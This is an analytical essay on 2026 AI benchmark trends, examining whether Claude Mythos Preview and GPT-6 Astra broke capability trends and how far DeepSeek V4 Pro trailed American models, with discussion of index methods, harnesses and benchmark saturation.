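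Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, is often grouped with Naam, but the objection Mowshowitz quotes from him isn't about the index. Marcus said that Mythos Preview was not artificial general intelligence, that Anthropic had tuned it to particular things, and that it was no better at biology than its predecessor. The uneven results partly support him, but his claim about biology is too strong, since the model scored 89% on a test of reading figures from biology papers, compared with 75% for Opus 4.6 and 77% for human experts. A model can also be five months ahead of a trend while falling far short of general intelligence.

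### Benchmarks on and off the line

*How good is Mythos?* also fits trends to individual benchmarks, using only models from before Mythos Preview.

| Benchmark | Subject | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software problems | 10 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder software problems | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | 1.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert academic questions | 1.2 |
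| OSWorld | Operating a computer | About 0 |
| CTI-REALM | Detecting cyberattacks | About 0 |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known software flaws | About 0 |

Mythos Preview's biggest lead over the trend is on SWE-bench Verified, the least reliable of the tests. OpenAI had checked 138 of its 500 problems and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty problems, and memorised answers are one likely explanation. Scores on the test had also barely changed for nearly a year, which flattened the trend and made any gain look like many months of progress.

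SWE-bench Pro is better evidence, but in Anthropic's memorisation check, the median estimated probability that the model had memorised a solution was 42% there, compared with 35% on SWE-bench Verified. Either the newer test is also contaminated or the check doesn't work. Without SWE-bench Pro, the higher of the two public-index estimates drops by 0.9 points, or about three weeks of progress.

### Less than one month ahead on cyber tests, or seven

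The widest disagreement was about computer security, the main reason for restricting the model. *How good is Mythos?* pooled the security tests available in early May and put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of the trend, or 2.6 months at the 90th percentile. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released to the public within weeks of the announcement, 1.4 months ahead.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a very different result in June. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, using a modified ECI method, and compared each model with the linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5.

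Some of the confusion arose because people had tested two versions of the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. Neither could complete a harder simulation called Cooling Tower. Anthropic's partners received a stronger version in April, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it. Microsoft's CTI-REALM result, which was exactly on the predicted line, also came from the early version.

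The other source was saturation, which hides differences between models that score near the maximum on a test. These scores, which Anthropic published in May 2026, were measured with safeguards switched off.

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 65.2% | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench, out of 16 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Firefox test, complete successes | 0% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

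On CyberGym, Mythos Preview looks like another small improvement. *How good is Mythos?* treats this result as the strongest evidence against a large jump, but Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated. About 5% of its tasks are described too vaguely to solve reliably, and others may have unclear instructions. If the highest achievable score is 90% rather than 100%, the S-shaped formula behind these indices makes the rise from Opus 4.6's 67% to Mythos Preview's 83% about 1.6 times as large. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its reports in July.

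The Firefox result has the opposite problem. In this test, models try to exploit flaws that Mozilla has already fixed in its browser. Almost every successful attempt by Mythos Preview used the same two flaws, so the 250 attempts are far from independent. A model's score can jump from near zero to high once it learns to exploit those two flaws.

A pass mark can make steady progress look sudden, as the blogger Scott Alexander has pointed out. For example, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps on AISI's company network, but Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt. Epoch AI avoids this distortion by measuring the average number of steps completed instead of counting complete successes.

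Epoch AI's estimate is the better one for the ability to exploit known flaws, because it includes the April version and tests on which scores could still rise. The estimate isn't precise. At the low end of its interval, Mythos Preview was no further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5 was at its central estimate. *How good is Mythos?* also points out that GPT-5.5 cost four or five times less per token, so GPT-5.5 might do better than Mythos Preview on an equal budget.

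### More flaws found, and more money spent looking

Finding unknown flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence for a jump is weaker there. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations. The number was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But the count depends on effort as well as skill:

flaws found = spending × flaws found per dollar

Spending rose sharply at the same time. Project Glasswing offered partners up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had its own programme. A large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

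The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code. The maintainers of the program curl had already used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. But curl is a single, unusually well-checked program, and Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite human researchers.

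The closest thing to a controlled comparison is an internal Anthropic test with about 830 starting points in open-source software. Mythos Preview found at least a basic flaw from 77% of them, and Opus 4.8 from 38.5%. This suggests a real gain in skill, but the test holds the tasks constant but not the budget, and it also measures the ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI thinks the main practical advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Both save human time, so partners could act on more of the flaws they found.

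### What the next models did

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April and conceded that it was weaker than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the old line, which is less than a month ahead and within the margin of error. Opus 4.8 was also on trend. Neither model affected Anthropic's slope ratio, because the test ignores models that don't set a record. A company could release several ordinary models after a jump, and its ratio would stay just as high.

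In June Anthropic released the successor to Mythos Preview as one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on Anthropic's index, and Opus 5 scored 162.1 in July. Mythos Preview's score looks like about 161 on the April chart. The old trend line would have risen about 4 points between April and late July, so the lead over it had shrunk from five months to about two and a half. Anthropic refits the index each time, and the intervals are wide, but these scores look more like a single jump than a lasting change of slope. Anthropic didn't see Opus 5 as a further acceleration either.

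The public index supports the same conclusion, since its record stayed close to the 14-point trend when Fable 5 came out. The main contrary evidence is METR's study of Anthropic's internal data, which found a speed-up of 1.9 times. That is almost the same as Anthropic's lower ratio from April, but the study covers a longer period and more models, so it is much stronger evidence of a lasting change within the company.

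Mythos Preview's lead on security tests lasted longer for some skills than for others. Opus 5 scored 10.1 on ExploitBench in July, slightly above Mythos Preview, though Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on security tasks. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 succeeded completely in 52% of attempts, compared with 71% for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 had reached 88%. Anthropic reported in September that its next versions matched or beat Mythos 5 across its security tests.

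### Size, research or AI assistance

Mowshowitz thinks Mythos Preview was above the trend simply because it was bigger. Given its size and the time since the previous models, he doesn't consider it a break in the trend, though he calls Anthropic's renewed ability to increase size a break in itself. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, he takes Opus 4.7's return to the old trend line as confirmation, because it came from the same company at almost the same time without the extra size. Mythos Preview also cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, which is consistent with a larger model.

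But the ordinary trend already includes growth in training runs, so size explains the lead only if this run was larger than that growth would predict. Ho and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds roughly 8.5 points on the public index. If points on Anthropic's scale are similar, a lead of 5.8 points would take about five times the expected compute. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic used around 10^27 FLOP, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that this is about what the industry's long-run trend predicts. If that guess is right, the run may still have been far above Anthropic's own trend, which would fit a model well ahead of earlier Claude models but only slightly ahead of the industry.

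Anthropic attributes the gain to human research. It interviewed the people who made the advances it could identify, and they had made them without much help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support publicly because the details are commercially sensitive. Anthropic also had an interest in the answer, since attributing the gain to AI would have brought it closer to its own safety threshold. Human research and greater model size may both have contributed, because the advance may have been a way to train a larger model well.

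AI assistance is the hardest explanation to assess. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. The figure comes from an informal poll of 130 volunteers, and in any case it describes help with later models, not with the one that had just set the record. Even taken at face value, it doesn't mean that progress was four times as fast, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. A simple way to express this is

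speed of progress = productivity^e

where a smaller e means that compute holds researchers back more. Anthropic said that doubling the speed of progress would take roughly ten times the measured gain, or a factor of 40, which implies an e of 0.19. The poll result would then speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3. Greenblatt estimated 1.75 from the same poll, which implies an e of 0.40, and at that value a productivity gain of 5.6 times would be enough to double the speed.

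In July, Anthropic still estimated the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two and said AI helped more with carrying out engineering work than with research judgement. METR later attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 to AI. The two accounts are compatible if people made the advance behind Mythos Preview and AI contributed more to later progress, but Anthropic hasn't published enough for outsiders to check whether this happened.

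## GPT-6 Astra: a jump on one benchmark and the trend on an index

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched that March, Astra scored 62.7%, about twice the previous record. The best score in March had been about 0.5%. On the ECI, Astra advanced about as far as the existing trend predicted. The two results are compatible, because a score on a single test can rise sharply while ability grows steadily. But this explains the September rise much better than the earlier rise from about 0.5% to the previous record.

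### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games. The model receives each frame of a game as text but isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to discover both by making moves, then plan a way through several levels. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark's designers tested the games on about 500 members of the public. People can solve every game, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it.

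The score measures how efficiently a model plays compared with this baseline. The baseline leaves out people who failed a level, so an ordinary player doesn't score 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The table lists official scores for some leading models. The ECI scores come from a single edition of Epoch AI's table, which predates Astra.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | ECI |
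|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 155.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1 June | 1.5% | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% | Not yet listed |

A trend drawn through the raw percentages would be badly misleading. Between March and June the record rose by about one percentage point. At that rate, the rise from 1.5% to 30.16% would have taken about five years, but it took less than two months.

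### Five points in 133 days

In Epoch AI's September edition of the index, the record rose from 162 for GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, to 167 for Astra. The yearly rate is

5 / 133 × 365 = 13.7 points,

almost exactly the 14 points a year of the trend since 2024. Both scores are rounded, so the true step could be anywhere from 4 to 6 points, or 11 to 16 points a year.

Both scores have to come from the same edition of the index. SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter* reports launch-day scores of 169 for Astra and 163 for the previous best. Subtracting the September edition's 162 for the previous best from Astra's launch-day 169 would give a gain of 7 points, or 19 points a year, and suggest an acceleration that appears in neither edition.

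The index is too imprecise to show that Astra was exactly on trend. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9, which is wider than the gap between its score and Astra's. The index could not detect a lead of a month or two over the trend.

### Steady growth on an S-shaped curve

In the ECI's formula, a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, C − D, and on the benchmark's slope, α. Under this formula, steady growth in capability can look like a jump in the score. For example, a benchmark could have a slope of 0.21, Epoch AI's estimate for the older ARC-AGI puzzles, while capability rises by 7 points every six months.

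| Months from the midpoint | C − D | Expected score | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| −18 | −21 | 1.2% | |
| −12 | −14 | 5.0% | 3.8 points |
| −6 | −7 | 18.7% | 13.7 points |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 31.3 points |
| +6 | +7 | 81.3% | 31.3 points |
| +12 | +14 | 95.0% | 13.7 points |
| +18 | +21 | 98.8% | 3.8 points |

Capability grows at the same rate throughout, but someone who saw only the scores would probably conclude that little was happening, then that a breakthrough had arrived, and then that progress had stalled.

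To apply the formula to Astra, it helps to convert scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which rise by α for every point of capability. Opus 5's 30.16% is −0.84 in log-odds. Its ECI score was almost the same as that of GPT-5.5 Pro, so Astra was about 5 points ahead of it. With a slope of 0.21, Astra's log-odds should have been

−0.84 + 0.21 × 5 = 0.21,

which is an expected score of 55%. Astra scored 62.7%. The rise in September is therefore close to what ordinary progress would produce on the steep part of an ordinary curve.

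The earlier rise, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, is much harder to explain this way. Opus 5 was 6.6 ECI points ahead, which should have taken the score from 0.5% to about 2%, but it scored 30%. No single slope fits both this rise and Astra's. ARC-AGI-3 may have a steeper curve than the older puzzles, but explaining Opus 5's score would take a slope of about 0.67, and with that slope Astra should have scored 92%.

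### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes each model with one number, so two models with the same ECI score should do equally well on any test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were half a point apart on the index, yet one scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and the other 30.16%. Something that the index barely measures made a large difference to scores on these games.

One candidate is the ability to build a compact working model of an unfamiliar situation. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it had invented for the game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. Other models had done something similar, but less precisely. When allowed to run its own code, Astra built small tools for individual games, including a maze solver and a program that predicted how patrols would move.

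An average over many tests dilutes a gain in a single skill like this one. Suppose a new method makes a model perform on one benchmark as if it were 20 ECI points more capable, and changes nothing on the other 40. If all the benchmarks count equally, the index rises by about half a point, or two weeks of normal progress. So an index score on the trend line doesn't rule out a break from the trend in a narrow skill.

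ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". The evidence for a jump is much stronger for tasks like these games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, than for capability in general. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

### 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

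ARC Prize published two scores for Astra at launch, using two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember between moves.

The Standard harness is deliberately basic and works the same way for every company's models. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and summarises a long history instead of cutting it off.

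| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

The adapter mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting, presumably because the model didn't have to keep rediscovering the rules.

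Astra's 62.7% is the right figure to compare with earlier records, because the earlier official scores also came from the Standard harness. Many news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes scores from two different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol.

Sol would have done better with the adapter too. In July, OpenAI tested Sol on the public games with both memory settings switched on, and its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it used a sixth as many output tokens. The same increase in log-odds would raise its score on the official games from 7.8% to about 25%. Better memory explains a good part of the gap between 7.8% and 99.9%, but Astra would still be far ahead.

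Even the Standard harness changed somewhat. Around the time of the Opus 4.8 test, ARC Prize reworded the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*). Opus 4.8 also exceeded the $10,000 testing limit, and Astra's best Standard run cost more than twice that limit. These changes may explain some of the rise since the spring, but nobody has published a test that would show how much.

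The adapter is arguably fairer for comparisons with people, because people remember what they were thinking on the previous move. With it, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. It now reports labeled results from both harnesses.

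### Mathematics, software and the choice of tests

Astra's lead over its rivals depended heavily on the subject. It was clearly ahead in mathematics. The software company Vellum relays scores of 97.6% for Astra and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Because scores flatten out near 100%, this gap of about 10 percentage points is as large in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 85%. The estimate is rough, because the set has only a few dozen problems and one answer changes the score by more than two percentage points.

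Astra's results in software engineering were mixed. SentiSense reports that Astra scored 67 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents at launch, compared with 70 for Fable 5.1, but Astra led narrowly on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57.7% to 55.8%. Epoch AI's scores by subject show the same contrast as the headline results, with Astra ahead in mathematics and behind in software engineering.

The choice of how much each subject counts in an overall index can change the conclusion. On Artificial Analysis's general index, Astra scored 61 at launch, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Fable 5.1. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Artificial Analysis then revised the index twice. Four days after the launch, it removed GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy, and added new tests, which cut Fable 5.1's lead over Astra to 2 points. Three days later, it added tests of terminal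 work and business automation, and Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53. After the second revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points above Sol.

Within about a week, the index went from showing no progress between Sol and Astra to showing a clear gain, although neither model had changed. The new tests may well be better, since more of their questions are private and the old tests had stopped separating the best models. But this is a good reason to recalculate older models' scores whenever an index changes its tests.

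### Releases since September

Astra did not change Epoch AI's estimate of the trend. Of the later releases, only Claude Fable 5.2, at the upper edge of the prediction interval, is even slight evidence of a faster trend.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports gains over the September model of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and 9 points on a test of scientific work, both at less than a third of the cost. These are the company's own figures for tests it chose, so they can't place the model on the ECI's trend line. They suggest that much of the improvement was in efficiency, which an index of best scores doesn't measure.

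Fable 5.2 also jumped on a single benchmark. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, Fable 5.2 led Astra by only 4.4 points. Anthropic says the model improved even on robot tasks it was never explicitly trained for, which might mean it gained a new skill. But both older models were already approaching the steep part of the curve, and three scores are too few to estimate how steep it is.

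## DeepSeek V4 Pro: how far behind was China's best model?

In the spring of 2026, two institutions gave opposite impressions of how far Chinese AI trailed American AI. In mid-April, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one and called the gap "effectively closed". On 1 May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government body, published test results that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about 8 months behind the American frontier.

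The two figures measure different things for different models. Stanford's figure compares two popularity scores from March, a month before DeepSeek released V4 Pro. CAISI's figure is a lag, the time between one group reaching a level of capability and another reaching it.

V4 Pro is an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model uses 49 billion of them for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, its training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3's. Chris McGuire, one of three fellows who assessed the release in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), put it only narrowly ahead of two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1.

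### Nine benchmarks on one scale

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks, PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, are held out, so models should not have trained on their tasks. PortBench is CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. CAISI weighted the domains equally and split each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks, which gives the weights in the table.

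| Domain | Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 10% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 10% | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 10% | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 20% | 79% | 63% | 46% |
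| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 6.7% | 99% | 94% | 96% |

To combine the results, CAISI fitted a one-parameter item response model, which is the ECI's formula with two changes. All tasks have the same slope, so they differ only in difficulty, and the fit uses individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks.

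With equal slopes, the gap between two models' capability scores fixes the ratio of their odds on any task. CAISI scaled the scores so that 200 points multiply the odds by 3. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800, so the ratio between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro is

3^((1260 − 800) / 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5.

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) are therefore roughly 12 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 58% chance, and if V4 Pro has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance.

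The benchmark totals suggest a much smaller gap than this. On the cyber test, scores of 71% and 32% amount to only a fivefold difference in odds. Totals understate the ratio because every benchmark contains tasks that are easy for both models or nearly impossible for both. Suppose a test has three tasks, on which V4 Pro's chances of success are 1%, 50% and 99%, for an average of 50%. A model with 12.5 times the odds on every task would average only 68%.

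The factor of 12 is also an average over very different subjects. V4 Pro equalled GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but solved fewer than half as many cyber tasks, so the weights matter. A plain average of the nine scores puts GPT-5.5 about 14 percentage points ahead, while CAISI's weights put it 20 points ahead. Weighting by domain makes sense, because otherwise adding a fourth mathematics contest would make V4 Pro look better. But it also gives half the total weight to the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst.

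CAISI got its 8-month estimate by comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5, which performed similarly and came out in August 2025. Random error in the scores makes little difference to this estimate. The American frontier took eight and a half months to rise from roughly V4 Pro's level to GPT-5.5's, gaining about 54 points a month. The 95% interval on V4 Pro's score is ±28 points, which at that rate is about two weeks in either direction. A different mix of tests could easily change the estimate by more than that.

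### Two months on DeepSeek's benchmarks

CAISI also calculated that DeepSeek's own results would imply a lag of only about two months. DeepSeek had compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its main table has scores for both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on 21 benchmarks. V4 Pro scored higher on eight and lower on 13, but eight of those 13 gaps were less than 2 percentage points. Counting that as a draw would put V4 Pro level with models about two months old.

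DeepSeek itself reported that V4 Pro fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning, which suggested a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". In the company's internal agent tests, V4 Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. McGuire considered DeepSeek's admission of a lag broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead.

The two sets of results share only two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, and hardly conflict on them. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score of 90%. On the seven benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four, including three mathematics contests on which both models scored close to the maximum. It lost by 14 to 17 points on the other three: the cyber test, PortBench and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's main table includes no cyber test or abstract puzzles.

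CAISI's data only weakly support the explanation that DeepSeek tuned V4 Pro for well-known public tests, so that it does worse on private ones. V4 Pro fell from 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified to 44% on the private PortBench, while Opus 4.6 fell only from 79% to 60%. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fell about as much as V4 Pro, from 73% to 41%. PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from middling ones. If so, DeepSeek's benchmarks made V4 Pro look close to the frontier mainly because they were too easy to show the difference.

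### What a lead of 2.7% means

Stanford's figure comes from the Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of 1,464.

On a chess-style scale, the difference in points determines how often one side should win:

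win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

Excluding ties, voters should prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100, which is a modest lead. This win rate is a meaningful measure of the lead, but the percentage difference in scores is not, because the scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is on the ECI. Subtracting 1,000 points from every model's score would raise the American lead to 8.4%, and adding 1,000 would lower it to 1.6%, without changing any of the predicted win rates.

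The percentage still made headlines. Caixin Global published *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) on 14 April, and Fortune (2026) wrote that China had nearly closed the gap. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in 2023. The 2023 figures are differences in the share of questions answered correctly on other benchmarks, so the comparison mixes two unrelated units.

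Chinese models had gained ground since May 2023, when the American lead on the Arena was more than 300 points, enough for a win rate of about 85%. They had made most of that gain by February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was only 5 points behind. The gap then widened to 39 points, more than the 22 points separating the top four American companies, so it is generous to call it "effectively closed".

Votes also measure something narrower than the ability to solve hard problems. When both answers to an everyday question are good, voters choose by taste, so a more capable model gains little. Stanford HAI itself cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argue that companies can raise their ratings by adapting their models to the Arena, without improving them in general.

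### Turning scores into months

Measuring the lag in months avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero, but there are several ways to calculate it. The blogger scaling01 (2026) describes three in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. New models appear at irregular intervals, and a Chinese model's score almost never exactly matches an American model's. One method measures the lag from the release of the American model with the next-higher score, which tends to make the lag too short. Another uses the American model with the next-lower score, which tends to make it too long. The third fits a line through the American records and measures from the date when the line passed the Chinese model's score.

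R1 shows how much the choice can matter. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, and it scores 139.3 on the ECI.

| Method | American reference point | R1's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Next model above | o1 (142.7), 17 December 2024 | 1.1 months |
| Fitted line | Line passes 139.3 on about 4 November 2024 | 2.5 months |
| Next model below | o1-mini (136.6), 12 September 2024 | 4.3 months |

These scores come from more than one edition of the index, but the editions differ too little to change which models were R1's neighbours.

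scaling01 prefers fitted lines for both countries, because they favour neither side and show whether the gap is growing. The drawback is that a line smooths over real breaks. A Chinese model that suddenly caught up would still appear to lag, since the older Chinese models would hold the line down.

All three methods look backward and ask when the frontier was at the level the follower has now reached. Another question is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. If both countries progress along straight lines, the two lags are

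backward lag = score gap / leader's yearly gain

forward lag = score gap / follower's yearly gain.

Suppose the gap is 7 points, and the leader gains 14 points a year while the follower gains 10. The follower is then 6 months behind by the first measure and 8.4 months behind by the second. The second measure, the forward lag, is less certain because it is a forecast.

This distinction explains why CAISI could leave out the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which was so far above V4 Pro that it can't be the next model up. But Mythos Preview would matter a great deal to a forecast of when China will catch up with the best American model.

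Stanford's 39-point gap puts the best Chinese model roughly five months behind, since the top American rating on the Arena rose by 98 points between February 2025 and March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. That lag is much closer to CAISI's result than the headlines suggested, even though it comes from the same data as the claim that the gap had "effectively closed".

### Every frontier model since 2023

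Epoch AI has the longest record of the lag, having applied the same rule to ECI scores from 2023 to the start of 2026. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model so far and finds the last date when the leading American model was no better. Scores within 1 point count as equal. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, released in March 2023. By the end of the series, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

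Small differences in score can decide when a Chinese model counts as having caught up. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 and o3 scored 146.8, so Qwen3-Max missed the 1-point tolerance by half a point. The 90% interval for Qwen3-Max's score, 139.8 to 153.2, is much wider than that gap. The average lag over three years is therefore more reliable than the lag on any one day.

Under this rule, the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. Epoch AI's seven-month average includes all the days when the lag was growing. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5 just after V4 Pro's release, when the lag should be near its lowest. CAISI's eight-month lag is therefore a worse result for China than a direct comparison with Epoch AI's average suggests, although the two organisations used different tests.

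### A government judging a rival

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, and the Trump administration instructed it in the AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese frontier models. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a study of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that "American AI dominates".

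CAISI's main defense against the charge of bias is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. Consistent with this, it kept the three mathematics contests, where V4 Pro did well. But the choice can't have been entirely blind, because the 2025 evaluation had already found DeepSeek weakest in software engineering and cyber tasks, which now make up 40% of the weight. A government concerned with security would also have its own reasons to test those two domains. CAISI's chart contrasting its own benchmarks with DeepSeek's is less balanced than the overall score because, according to its caption, the CAISI benchmarks it shows are those on which V4 Pro lags.

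Keeping the private tests' tasks secret prevents models from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them, and CAISI had not yet published a full description of PortBench. The cyber score, which counted for a fifth of the weight, has another weakness: CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and used its statistical model to estimate the overall result. One cyber test may also not be typical. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a July study in which the UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap for open-weight models on its narrow cyber tasks than elsewhere.

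CAISI ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced the company's GPQA Diamond score to rule out a faulty setup. That is good evidence that the setup was sound for question-answering tests, but weak evidence for tasks where the model works as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's score for Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below the one in DeepSeek's report, while its score for V4 Pro was almost 7 points below. DeepSeek had used its own agent software, whereas CAISI ran every model with a single agent setup and token limit. Either DeepSeek's software inflated V4 Pro's score or CAISI's lowered it.

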